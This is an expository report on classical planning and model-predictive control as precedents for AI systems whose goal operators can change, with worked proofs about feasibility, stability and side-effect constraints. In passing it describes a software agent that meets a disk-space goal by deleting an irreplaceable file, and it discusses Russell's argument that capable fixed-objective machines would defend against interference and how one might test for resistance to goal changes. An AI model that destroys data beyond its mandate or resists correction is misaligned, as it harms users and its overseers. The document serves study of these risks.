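# Classical planners and model-predictive control as precedents for AI systems that take their goal as an input

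## Systems that take their goal as an input

Many machines choose their own actions but get their objective from someone else. A satellite navigation unit finds the route, but the driver types the destination. Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that dates from the 1960s, and model-predictive control, which engineers developed in the 1970s for chemical plants, both work this way. The operator supplies the objective as an explicit part of the input, a program computes how to achieve it, and the operator can later replace it. Goal-conditioned policies, a newer approach in robotics, also take a goal from outside but compute their response with a trained neural network. Some AI researchers cite the two older designs as evidence that far more capable systems could stay safe and correctable by the same means. Whether they are right depends on what those designs achieved and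 how much of that still holds when a neural network replaces one of the parts.

In the navigation unit, the state is the car's current position, and an action is a drive along one stretch of road to the next junction. The model is the map, with a travel time for each stretch, and the unit uses it to predict where an action leads and how long it takes. The goal is the destination, and the cost is the total travel time in minutes, where lower is better. If a driver on the way to the airport enters a hospital's address, the unit searches again from the current position and returns a route to the hospital. The map and the search procedure stay the same, and the airport plays no part in the new calculation. The destination is the unit's goal input, the part of the input that specifies what the system is to achieve, separate from its knowledge of how the world works.

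### Three designs

A classical planner works like the navigation unit, but with facts instead of places. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) define a planning problem by a set of elementary facts, a set of actions, an initial state and a goal. Each action is described by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, and these descriptions together form the action model. In their example, a person is inside a locked home without the keys, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. Forward search lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the initial state, applies one, and repeats the process from the resulting state until the goal facts are true. The resulting plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. If the operator changes the goal to "inside, with the door unlocked", the same action model yields a shorter plan that ends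 once the door is unlocked. In PDDL, the usual language for such problems, a "domain" definition holds the actions and a separate "problem" definition holds the initial state and the goal (*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, 2025). The design relies on the strong assumptions that the program has complete knowledge of the initial state, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that nothing changes except through the actions in the model.

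Model-predictive control (MPC) drops the assumption that the world holds still in the meantime. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe the loop. At each time step the controller measures the state and uses its model to predict the results of candidate input sequences over the next N steps, the horizon. It selects the cheapest sequence that satisfies the constraints, applies only the first input, discards the rest and measures again. Consider a heated tank whose operator wants a temperature r, the setpoint. The controller could minimise

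Σ [ q·(yₖ − r)² + w·(Δuₖ)² ], summed over the steps k = 1, …, N,

where yₖ is the predicted temperature, Δuₖ is the change in heater power, and the weights q and w set the price of inaccuracy against the price of abrupt adjustments. Constraints stand beside this cost function: heater power between zero and its maximum, say, and a temperature below 90 degrees. A hard constraint excludes any plan that breaks it, while a soft one permits the breach at a stated price. When the operator moves the setpoint from 60 to 70 degrees, one number in the formula changes and the next computation already aims at 70. Chemical plants suited the method because they change slowly, which gave the computers of the 1970s time to finish; robots now solve such problems tens or hundreds of times a second.

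*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats classical planning as a special case of model-predictive control in which actions are discrete and fully predictable, the horizon runs until the system reaches the goal, and the cost is zero for a state that satisfies the goal and infinite for any other.

In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) writes it as π(a | s, g), the probability of action a given situation s and goal g. The goal might be a waypoint for a mobile robot or a desired position for an object. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, the goal is the instruction. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control,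 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that an operator or a higher-level planner can change g without retraining the network, and calls the policy steerable in this practical sense. The design doesn't require a search at the moment of use, because the network computes an action directly from the situation and the goal, with parameters that its developers tuned beforehand over a large collection of goals.

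### Search and trained function

Classical planners, model-predictive controllers (MPCs) and goal-conditioned policies can look alike to an operator, because each takes a goal and produces behaviour. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes both planners and trained networks as functions from inputs to outputs, and distinguishes them by how they produce the output. A learner derives the function from data or experience. A solver, such as a planner, needs no training and uses a model to compute the output for each input on request. Lee makes the same point in engineering terms, describing reinforcement learning as moving computation from control time to training time. The goal in a classical planner or an MPC is therefore an argument to a search that runs anew each time, whereas in a goal-conditioned policy it is one more input to a function that training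 has already fixed.

Planners and learned policies differ in how they handle unusual goals. A planner uses the same search procedure for every goal, so it does not matter whether anyone has requested the goal before. If its model is right and the search finds a plan, that plan reaches the goal. If no plan exists, a planner that exhausts the possibilities can report failure. A policy returns an action for any goal in the right format, but only training connects that action to the goal. Policies are most dependable in regions that the training goals covered well, according to Lee, and they can fail abruptly on goals outside the trained region. Even inside it, training on some goals does not guarantee success on all of them. Geffner went further and argued that learners can deal with new problems only after experience of related ones. He was writing about the networks of 2018, which were far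 smaller than current ones, and experiments would have to determine how distant a "related" problem can now be.

Search depends entirely on the model. Lee warns that an optimiser may favour actions that exploit a model error. If a flood has carried off a bridge that is still on the map, the navigation unit will direct drivers to the river because the missing bridge makes the route look short. The search also has to finish before the controller's deadline, which is hard for a robot whose feet or fingers keep making and breaking contact with things. These are good reasons to train a policy instead. Engineers also combine the approaches, using a policy to supply the first guess for a search or an MPC to guide the training of a policy. A search can even run on a learned world model, a network trained to predict the results of actions, in place of a hand-written model. Such a hybrid keeps the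 planner's generality only if the goal goes into the search rather than the trained function, and only as far as the learned model is accurate.

### Four properties that "controllable" can mean

People who call such systems controllable may mean that operators can change the goal, that the system then pursues the new goal, that it stays within set limits, or that it does not resist having its goal changed. Each of these can be true without the others.

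Retargeting here means that an operator replaces the goal input and the system pursues the new goal. The operator needs an interface for changing the goal, which can be as simple as a text box. A chess program with checkmate hard-coded as its goal has no such interface. The system must also pursue the goal it is given. A robot arm with an instruction field isn't retargetable if its network has learned to pick up the cup whatever the instruction.

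Respecting limits is separate from pursuing a given goal. A navigation unit may faithfully pursue a new destination along a closed road, while a machine that never moves respects every limit but achieves nothing. MPC expresses limits explicitly as constraints. Training by itself offers no equivalent assurance. Lee writes that a randomised policy supplies exploration during training, "not a safety certificate", and that actuator limits and any independent safety monitor remain necessary.

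Absence of resistance means that a system does not act against its operators' attempts to change its goal. It is central to correctability, the operators' ability to stop, redirect or repair a system without its working against them. A navigation unit easily meets this criterion, but there are several possible explanations for why a system does. It may have no actions that could affect its operators, it may have such actions but no reason to take them, or it may have a reason but be prevented by something else. An AI agent that can write messages and run code has far more ways to affect its operators, so a precedent that rests on the first explanation would not carry over to it.

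### Independent safety layers

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without the pilot's help. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce what this report calls an independent safety layer, a separate mechanism that can limit, override or shut off a controller without its cooperation. In this case, the pilot was the controller and the automatic system was the safety layer.

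Such a layer sits between the controller and the machine. It receives the current state and the controller's requested action, lets the action through if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes another. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an older arrangement, the Simplex architecture, which has three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. For industrial plants, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls for physical separation and diverse technology, such as relief valves, so that one fault does not disable every protection at once.

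Hobbs and colleagues emphasise that a properly assured mechanism of this kind guarantees safety whatever the primary controller is. This makes it very useful in practice, but it also means that a clean record is no evidence of a good controller, since the guarantee would hold even with an unconscious pilot at the controls. If a refinery running under MPC never exceeds its pressure limit, the reason may be the constraints in the MPC, a relief valve, or the staff on shift. To apportion the credit, one would need to know how often the other protections had to act. The mechanism also only enforces limits. It does not make a planner pursue the goal its operator meant, and because it works without the controller's cooperation, it can succeed even with a controller that would resist if it could.

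The layer's guarantee also depends on a model. The layer has to intervene while a safe way out still exists. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. To intervene early enough, the layer needs its own model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from the model are invalid when the real machine deviates significantly from it. They regard the method as a way to add to confidence in the primary controller, not as a substitute for that confidence.

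### The claim, the doubt and the evidence

In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) proposed AI systems that plan with a learned world model. They would choose actions to minimise a task objective, which measures the distance from the goal, and immutable "guardrail" objectives, which ensure safety. He described the multistep version as identical to model-predictive control. He said these systems would be "controllable & safe" by design rather than by fine-tuning.

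*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the control problem to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This model includes both planners that receive a goal and controllers that minimise a cost. Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. If he is right, existing planners may be docile because of their limited capabilities rather than their design. His argument depends heavily on the objective being fixed, and an operator can replace a planner's goal between searches, though not during one.

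Proofs, records of use and controlled experiments provide different kinds of evidence in this dispute. A proof about a planner can cover every start state and every goal that the model can express, including goals that no one has tried. But it applies to the real machine only as far as the model does, and it establishes only the property stated in the theorem. A proof that plans reach their goals cannot show whether the system would resist a change of goal unless the model also includes the operator and the act of changing the goal.

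A record of use reflects factors the modeller left out, such as worn valves, late measurements and tired staff. Its weakness is selection, because operators mostly set goals they expect the system to handle, other protections operate at the same time, and firms have little incentive to write up projects they abandoned. Thirty years without resistance is also weak evidence if the system had no means of resisting.

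Controlled experiments can separate causes that are hard to tell apart in a record. An experimenter can replace the planner with a trained network while keeping the task, the limits and the safety layer the same, change the goal halfway through, and compare the results. The findings hold for the systems and tasks tested, and the systems change quickly. A robot that continues its old task after a new instruction has failed to pursue the new goal, but that doesn't by itself show that it resisted the change. To test for resistance, the experimenter has to give the system both a way to interfere with the change and something to gain by doing so.

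## What can be proved about a classical planner

Classical planners are easier to prove things about than the other designs that take a goal as input, because a planning task consists of a finite set of facts and a finite set of actions. An example from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) shows what such proofs can and cannot establish. A user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. With invented file sizes, the case is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the disk is 95% full. A draft called paper.tex takes up 6% of the disk and has no backup, while two old logs take up 3% each and are backed up on tape.

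### The task and its two files

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) represents a planning task as ⟨F, I, A, G⟩, a standard form called STRIPS after a planner from 1971.

- F is a finite set of facts, such as "log1 is on the disk".
- I, a subset of F, is the start state.
- A is a finite set of actions. Each action a has preconditions Pre(a), a list Add(a) of facts it makes true and a list Del(a) of facts it makes false.
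- G, also a subset of F, is the goal.

A state s is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and every fact outside the set is false. An action a is possible in s if Pre(a) ⊆ s. It then leads to the state

δ(s, a) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

and all other facts stay as they were. A plan is a sequence of actions, each possible in the state that the previous one produced, whose final state contains every fact in G.

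STRIPS has no arithmetic, so each level of disk use needs its own fact. Deleting log1 from a disk that is 95% full has the preconditions "log1 is on the disk" and "the disk is 95% full". It removes both facts and adds "the disk is 92% full". Deleting paper.tex from the same state adds "the disk is 89% full" and "the disk is below 90%", the only fact in G. Similar actions cover the other levels, and one more action copies paper.tex to tape.

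A committee of researchers designed PDDL for the first international planning competition in 1998. According to its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language expresses the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they change. It deliberately leaves out advice about which action to use for which goal. The manual's example has a domain definition called "briefcase-world", with actions for putting things into a briefcase, taking them out, and moving the briefcase and its contents. A separate problem definition, "get-paid", places a briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck at home, with the paycheck inside the briefcase. Its goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck at home. To make the goal have the paycheck at the office too, a user would change one term in the problem definition and leave the domain definition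 as it is. According to Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, most planners require the two definitions in separate files, although the PDDL standard does not.

### Forward search and its guarantees

Forward search, as in the example of the locked home, applies one possible action after another until the goal facts are true. A branch fails if it reaches a state where no action is possible. The textbook version that Aiello and Georgievski present doesn't specify which action to pick. A working program tries the options systematically and records the states it has visited, because otherwise it could repeat an action forever, such as copying the same file to tape.

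A breadth-first program, for instance, tries all one-action plans before any two-action plan. From the start state of the disk example, it can delete paper.tex, delete either log, or copy paper.tex to tape. Deleting a log leaves the disk at 92%, copying leaves it at 95%, and deleting paper.tex brings it down to 89%, which meets the goal. The program therefore returns a one-action plan that destroys the only copy of the draft, and this plan is fully correct by the definition of the task.

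The first guarantee is soundness, meaning that every plan the algorithm returns reaches the goal. This is true because the algorithm adds an action only when its preconditions hold, updates the state exactly as the model specifies, and returns a plan only when the state contains every goal fact. The guarantee applies to any goal the operator chooses.

The second guarantee is completeness, which means that the algorithm finds a plan if one exists. F is finite, so there are finitely many states, and a systematic search eventually visits every state it can reach. If none of them satisfies the goal, the program can report that no plan exists. This depends on F being finite. Aiello and Georgievski note that if the language allows function symbols, which can generate infinitely many new facts, a search may run forever on a task that has no plan.

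### Checkers and certificates

These proofs are about an algorithm, and the program that implements it may contain bugs. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, list three guarantees of an optimal planner: its plans are correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and any task it reports as unsolvable has no solution. They argue that users should not take these guarantees on trust, and that a planner should output evidence that an independent program can check.

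Proving that a plan is correct is routine. Programs such as VAL and INVAL read the task and the plan, apply the actions one by one, and check that each is possible and that the goal holds at the end. The check doesn't depend on how the plan was found, so it works for a plan from any source, including a person or a neural network.

Confirming that no plan exists is harder, because there is nothing to run. Suppose the operator of the disk changes the goal to "below 80%". The three files together take up 12%, so deleting them all would only bring the disk down to 83%. A planner can supply an invariant, a property that stays true whatever actions are taken, so that a checker doesn't have to repeat the whole search. Here the invariant could be "disk use equals 95% minus the sizes of the missing files". The checker confirms that the invariant holds in the start state, that every action preserves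 it and that no goal state satisfies it, which together prove that the goal can't be reached. Eriksson and colleagues introduced certificates of unsolvability for a wide range of planning algorithms from 2017 onwards, and *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) deals with tasks in which timing matters.

Dold and colleagues extend the idea to prove that no plan costs less than some bound B. Their invariant describes pairs of a state and the cost of reaching it. It must hold for the start state at cost zero, remain true after every action, and be false for every goal state at a cost below B. If a plan cost less than B, every pair along it would satisfy the invariant, including the final pair, for which the invariant must be false. The group modified A*, the most common method for finding lowest-cost plans, to write this proof as a certificate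 while it searches. This increases the running time by only a constant factor, provided the same is true of the method that A* uses to estimate the remaining cost. Checking the certificate takes time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate, but the certificate grows with the number of states that the search generated.

### The computational price

This generality makes planning slow in the worst case. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow more than a billion. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means that memory proportional to some power of the task's size is enough, but every known method can need exponential time. The number of actions can also become very large. Aiello and Georgievski describe a freight problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the single action "load this container on this truck at this place"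 has 45 million instances. They add that similar situations arise in other applications, including NASA's Deep Space mission, which flew the Remote Agent planner.

Plain forward search is too slow for such tasks, partly because it tries actions that are irrelevant to the goal. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, which are estimates of the remaining cost derived automatically from the action model. A* always continues from the state with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first plan A* returns has the lowest possible cost. Heuristics often help a great deal, but they don't remove the worst case, and real planners run under a time limit. A planner with a time limit is still sound, since any plan it returns reaches the goal, but it is no longer complete. If it stops after an hour without an answer, the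 operator still doesn't know whether a plan exists.

### Constraints that override the goal

Weld and Etzioni wanted to keep the planner from deleting the draft without giving up efficient search. One option was a utility function that scores every outcome. They rejected it because the planner might then have to examine all plans to find the best, when any acceptable plan would do. They also rejected asking the agent to prove in a general logic that each action is harmless, which would take too long. Instead they added a restricted kind of rule, "dont-disturb", to ordinary planning. For the disk, the rule is

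dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) ),

which requires that any f that is on tape or exists as a file, or both, stays that way. Formally, take any sentence C, and fill in its variables with particular objects to get an instance Cθ. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance Cθ that holds in the start state also holds after each action.

Dont-disturb rules are judged against the start state, so the agent does not have to fix violations that already exist. If a rule protects a politician's files from outside readers and one file is already readable, the agent only has to avoid exposing more. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every dont-disturb rule, so no set of these rules can contradict itself.

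The planner Weld and Etzioni had in mind builds a plan by adding actions that achieve open subgoals. Before adding an action, it compares each of its effects with each rule and works out the condition under which the effect would break the rule. For deleting paper.tex, that condition is "paper.tex is not on tape". If the comparison doesn't rule out a conflict, the planner has to make one of four repairs.

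It can *disavow* the effect if the effect was already true at the start. If paper.tex had been missing then, deleting it would change nothing. But the file exists, so this repair does not work here.

The planner can *confront* the threat if the harmful effect happens only under some condition, by adding a subgoal that the condition be false when the action is taken. Deleting a file has no such condition, but moving the briefcase in the PDDL example does, because the paycheck moves with the briefcase only if it is inside. If a rule protected the paycheck's location at home, the planner would take the paycheck out before moving the briefcase.

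The planner can *evade* the violation by making the rule true in another way. The disk rule holds if paper.tex is on tape, so the planner adds that as a subgoal. The plan becomes "copy paper.tex to tape, delete paper.tex", which has two actions instead of one and ends at 89%.

Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and backtrack. The planner then finds "delete log1, delete log2", which also has two actions and ends at 95 − 3 − 3 = 89%. These deletions trigger the same test, but both logs are already on tape, so evasion adds no work.

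The rule excludes the one-action plan but allows either of the two-action plans. If there were only one log and no tape drive, no permitted plan would reach the goal and the agent would refuse the order. Dont-disturb rules therefore rank above the user's goal, much as Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics places human safety above obedience. They also stay in force when the goal changes. The test is fast, and its running time grows with the number of effects times the length of the rule. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict, because a rule cuts off branches, which can speed up the search, but can also force it much deeper before it finds a safe plan.

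A weaker rule, "restore", has to hold only at the end of the plan, and the goal takes priority over it. With restore(compressed(f)), an agent may decompress old mail files to look for a message but has to compress them again afterwards, unless the only way to achieve the user's goal leaves a file decompressed. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds a clean-up goal for each mess and drops any that it cannot achieve. This can leave an avoidable mess, because the first phase may pick an action with irreversible results where a cleaner one would have worked, and the second phase cannot undo that choice.

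Safety rules were slow to become part of standard planning. Weld sat on the committee that wrote PDDL, and the 1998 language had an optional field for safety constraints. According to *PDDL papers*, the ICAPS planning conference's history of the language, nobody used the field at the competition, and the version for 2000 dropped it. PDDL 3.0, written for the 2006 competition, introduced constraints on the whole course of a plan, along with preferences that a plan may break, though doing so lowers the plan's quality. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied a condition that must be false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, and it often outperformed discarding only the states that already violate the condition. In *R-HTN* (2026), agents that follow standing directives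 differ in how early they react. Some detect a violation only after it has happened, some predict it from the plan, and some find another plan that avoids it and still reaches the goal, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner does. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests language models as planners on PDDL tasks with an added counter of triggered dangers.

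### What the guarantee leaves out

With the rule in place, we can prove that no plan will destroy a file that has no backup, whatever the goal. But this guarantee covers only the harm that someone wrote down. If an auditor needs log1 on the disk tomorrow, nothing in the planning problem favors the plan that archives the draft over the plan that deletes the logs. If copying to tape overwrites last month's payroll and the action model omits this effect, both the planner and an independent checker will accept the plan. By definition, a plan only has to reach the goal and satisfy the constraints, so the planner gives no weight to anything that appears in neither.

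The proof also assumes, as Weld and Etzioni acknowledge, that the agent has complete knowledge of the start state, that its actions are predictable and that nothing else changes the world. These assumptions are standard in classical planning, but on a real computer each can fail even when the plan has passed every check. The tape with the old logs may be unreadable, so the agent destroys data that the rule was meant to protect. Another user may download a film while the agent is deleting files, so the disk ends at 94% and the agent misses its goal. The agent can also miss its goal on Unix systems because deleting a log that a running program still has open frees no space until the program closes it.

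Weld and Etzioni called their paper a call to arms and did not claim to have found the right way to represent harm. They left open how to drop the assumptions that the agent has complete information and that only its actions change the world. They also had no efficient way to make an agent conserve resources, because finding the plan that uses the least of a resource may again require examining every plan. Building an agent that also prevents others from doing harm seemed harder still. Such an agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

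### Planning with fewer side effects

Because someone has to write each dont-disturb rule in advance, Klassen and colleagues looked for methods that need less foresight. They define a side effect as any change to the state that is not explicitly specified in the goal, and their simplest method finds a plan that leaves as few facts changed as possible. They translate the task into another planning task in which the plan, after reaching the original goal, must include one bookkeeping action for every fact outside the goal. The action has a cost of zero if the fact has kept its initial value and one if it has changed. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve the new task, and Klassen and colleagues proved that its lowest-cost plans correspond exactly to the plans that leave the fewest facts changed.

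A plan that changes fewer facts is not always less harmful, as the disk example shows. Deleting paper.tex removes one file, deleting the logs removes two, and archiving the draft first also changes a fact about the tape. A planner that minimises the number of changed facts therefore deletes the only copy of the draft. Klassen and colleagues also count the effects on others. One method minimises the number of listed goals that other agents can no longer reach, and another minimises the number of listed plans that no longer work for them. If the list of goals included "the author can print paper.tex tomorrow", and the model had an action for copying files back from tape, the first method would rule out deleting paper.tex without archiving it first.

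They tested the methods on several small domains. In one, a robot truck on its way to a factory leaks oil on every square it touches, and a beaver and a raccoon cannot cross oily squares. The truck can clean up to three of them. The study recorded these results, with times that include the translation:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Animals' plans broken | Animals' goals blocked | Time in seconds |
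|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard planning) | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 | 21.0 |
| Broken plans | – | 1 | – | 7.1 |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 | 38.6 |

Changing fewer facts did not help the animals, but the methods that considered the animals' goals or plans reduced the damage from three to one. Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as standard planning in all 12 test problems. When the researchers added irrelevant objects to one storage problem, the time needed to find the plan with the fewest changes rose from about 8 seconds to more than 200.

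The methods still depend on a person to list the goals worth protecting, and Klassen and colleagues warn that an agent that protects those goals may disrupt unlisted ones. They consider only what others can do immediately after the agent finishes, not while it acts or in the longer run. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) describe non-physical side effects, which change what others know or believe, and show that a method from reinforcement learning can avoid some of them in certain cases. The plan that archives and deletes paper.tex has such an effect, since the paper's author still believes that the file is on the disk.

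### Errors in the action model

If the action model is missing a precondition, the planner returns plans that fail when someone carries them out. If the model has a precondition that the world does not, the planner may report that a task is impossible, with a valid certificate, when a person could do it easily. A missing effect is the most dangerous error of the three, because the plan can reach its goal while doing damage that no constraint could have caught. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) treats some incompleteness as inevitable in any complex real setting, whether people write the model or a machine learns it.

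Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect learned models to make matters worse in one respect. Traditionally the same people wrote the action model and the goal together, so the goal usually covered whatever the model could change. Someone who sets goals for a learned model may not know which facts it contains, or what a predicate such as "small" means in it. But a learned model with a large vocabulary may include side effects that its user never considered, which a planner could then avoid.

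The same paper reviews several ways to catch problems that the goal or the model leaves out. Since the early 1970s, researchers have built execution monitors, which compare what happens with what the plan predicted. A monitor can detect that the disk is at 94% instead of 89%, but only because disk use is among its facts. Other planners have users specify which features of the world are safe to change, which also works only for features in the model. A third approach offers the user several different plans. A user who knows that copying to tape overwrites the payroll can reject a plan that does this, even though the model has no fact for it, but this takes human effort that isn't always available. The standard competition problems are little help in comparing these methods because they assume that the list of facts and the goal are complete.

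## What can be proved about model-predictive control

Proofs about a classical planner cover one complete plan from start to goal. A model-predictive controller makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first action of each, so the machine may follow a path that matches none of the plans. It may violate a limit even if every plan respected all of them. Proofs about MPC therefore cover the whole series of plans. They establish whether the controller will find another plan at every later step, and whether the first actions together move the machine towards the setpoint.

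### The optimisation problem

Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in the textbook *Model Predictive Control*, set out the problem that the controller solves at each step. Given the measured state x, it chooses actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that minimise

ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N)

subject to four conditions:

- x₀ = x, so the plan starts from the measured state.
- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where f is the model.
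- (xₖ, uₖ) ∈ Z at every step, where Z contains the permitted combinations of state and action.
- x_N ∈ X_f, so the plan ends in a terminal set.

The stage cost ℓ scores a single step, like each term in the heated tank's cost function. The terminal cost V_f stands in for the cost of all steps beyond the horizon. The controller applies u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again. The goal input affects both costs and, in many designs, the terminal set.

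For a fixed goal, this loop defines a function from states to actions. An older method, dynamic programming, computes the whole function in advance, but this is impractical unless the state has very few variables. MPC computes it only for the state the machine is in. In one of the textbook's examples, a system obeys x' = x + u with u between −1 and 1, and a two-step controller steers it to zero. The controller's function is −3x/5, limited to the range −1 to 1. Engineers can also train a neural network to imitate such a function.

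### A cart and a wall

Suppose a cart has position p and velocity v. At each step p' = p + v and v' = v + u, where u lies between −1 (full braking) and 1. There is a wall at p = 10. The cart is at p = 1 with v = 4, and its setpoint is p = 10. Its controller plans two steps ahead, has no terminal set, and penalizes only distance from the setpoint.

An action changes the velocity first and the position one step later, so the cart will be at 5 after one step whatever the controller does. After two steps it will be at 9 + u₀. The controller accelerates with u₀ = 1 because the predicted positions, 5 and 10, break no limit and end at the setpoint. One step later the cart is at 5 with a velocity of 5. Its next position is 10 and the one after that is at least 14, so no two-step plan stays within the limit and the solver returns nothing.

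The acceleration made the crash worse but did not cause it. Even full braking from the start would have given positions of 5, 8, 10 and 11, so the crash was already unavoidable when the controller made its first decision. A two-step plan was too short to show this.

The engineer can fix this by requiring every plan to end at rest and extending the horizon to four steps, so that the cart has time to stop. From a velocity of 4, stopping takes at least four steps and 10 units of track, which would put the cart at 11, so no plan exists from the original starting state. The engineer learns this at the start, when it may still be possible to move the cart further back. From position 0 at the same velocity, full braking takes the cart through positions 4, 7 and 9 to a stop at 10, so a plan exists. The states from which a plan exists form the feasible region, and the guarantees of MPC apply only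 inside it.

### Why the next problem also has a solution

The terminal set must be control invariant, which means that from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. The set of all resting positions up to the wall qualifies, because a cart at rest stays at rest if u = 0. The proof then takes five steps.

1. At some moment the solver finds a plan u₀, …, u_{N−1} that respects the limits and ends at a state x_N in the terminal set.
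2. The controller applies u₀. If the model is exact, the machine is now at x₁, as predicted.
3. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{N−1} still lead from x₁ to x_N within the limits, but this plan is one action too short.
4. Since x_N is in the terminal set, some permitted action keeps the machine in that set. Appending it gives a plan of N actions.
5. The problem at x₁ therefore has at least one solution, and the same argument applies at every later step.

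For the cart that starts at position 0 with velocity 4, the first plan is to brake fully four times. After one step the cart is at position 4 with velocity 3, and the shifted plan is to brake fully three times and then apply u = 0.

Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The proof holds for any plan that satisfies the conditions, not only the optimal one. If the solver runs out of time, the controller can fall back on the shifted plan and stay within the limits.

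### Progress towards the setpoint

Recursive feasibility does not guarantee that the machine moves towards its setpoint. For example, the cart might start at rest at 0 with a setpoint of 10, a two-step horizon and plans that may end at rest at any position. The stage cost is (p − 10)² + u² and there is no terminal cost. Only the current and next positions count towards the cost, and both are 0 whatever the plan. Moving the cart would increase the u² term without reducing the position term, so the lowest-cost plan is to stay still. The controller finds this plan at every step, so it always has a solution and never breaks a limit, but the cart never moves.

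Stability rules this out. It means that a state that starts near the setpoint stays near it, and that the state converges to the setpoint over time. To prove it, the terminal cost must satisfy one more condition. For every state x in the terminal set, the action u that keeps the machine there must also satisfy

ℓ(x, u) + V_f(f(x, u)) ≤ V_f(x),

so that the terminal cost falls by at least the price of the extra step. Now compare the shifted plan with the old one. It omits the first step, which saves ℓ(x₀, u₀), and the appended step adds nothing on balance. The best plan at x₁ costs no more than the shifted plan, so the optimal cost falls at each step by at least the stage cost just paid. Since it cannot fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and this brings the state to the setpoint. Rawlings and colleagues compare the optimal cost to the energy stored in a mechanical system,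 which friction drains until the system comes to rest.

The motionless cart fails the condition because resting at 0 has a cost of 100 per step, while its terminal cost stays at zero. The simplest way to meet the condition is to make the setpoint, at rest, the only state in the terminal set. Staying there has zero cost, so V_f can be zero. More elaborate designs use a larger terminal set around the setpoint. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) treated this combination of terminal cost and terminal constraint, which became the usual way to prove stability. Unlike the feasibility proof, the basic version of the stability proof assumes that the solver finds the lowest-cost plan, which is hard to ensure when the model is nonlinear.

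### A new setpoint can leave no plan

If plans must end at the setpoint, changing the goal also changes the terminal set. With a four-step horizon, the cart can start at rest at 0 and reach a setpoint of 3 by speeding up to a velocity of 1, holding it, and stopping on time. If the operator moves the setpoint to 10, the solver returns nothing because no plan can reach it. A four-step plan that starts and ends at rest covers at most 4 units, with velocities of 0, 1, 2 and 1 over the four steps.

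The order was harmless, and a longer series of moves would have carried it out. The feasibility proof fails because the old plan ends at 3, which is no longer in the terminal set. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with a three-step controller. From the state (0.6, 2.3), the controller can reach a setpoint of (4.9, 0.245), but it has no plan when the setpoint switches to (−4.9, 0.2).

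Engineers could recompute the horizon and the terminal set for each new setpoint, but this may take too long while the machine is running. They could instead prepare a finite list of setpoints in advance, but the operator could then choose only from that list. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes another option, a separate unit called a reference governor that adjusts the operator's setpoint before passing it to the controller.

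*MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems* (Limon, Alvarado and colleagues, 2008) moved the adjustment into the optimisation. The solver chooses an artificial setpoint a together with the actions. The plan must bring the machine to a steady state at a, or close enough for a simple controller to take it there within the limits. The stage cost measures the distance to a, and a further term, such as T·(a − r)², penalises the distance between a and the operator's setpoint r.

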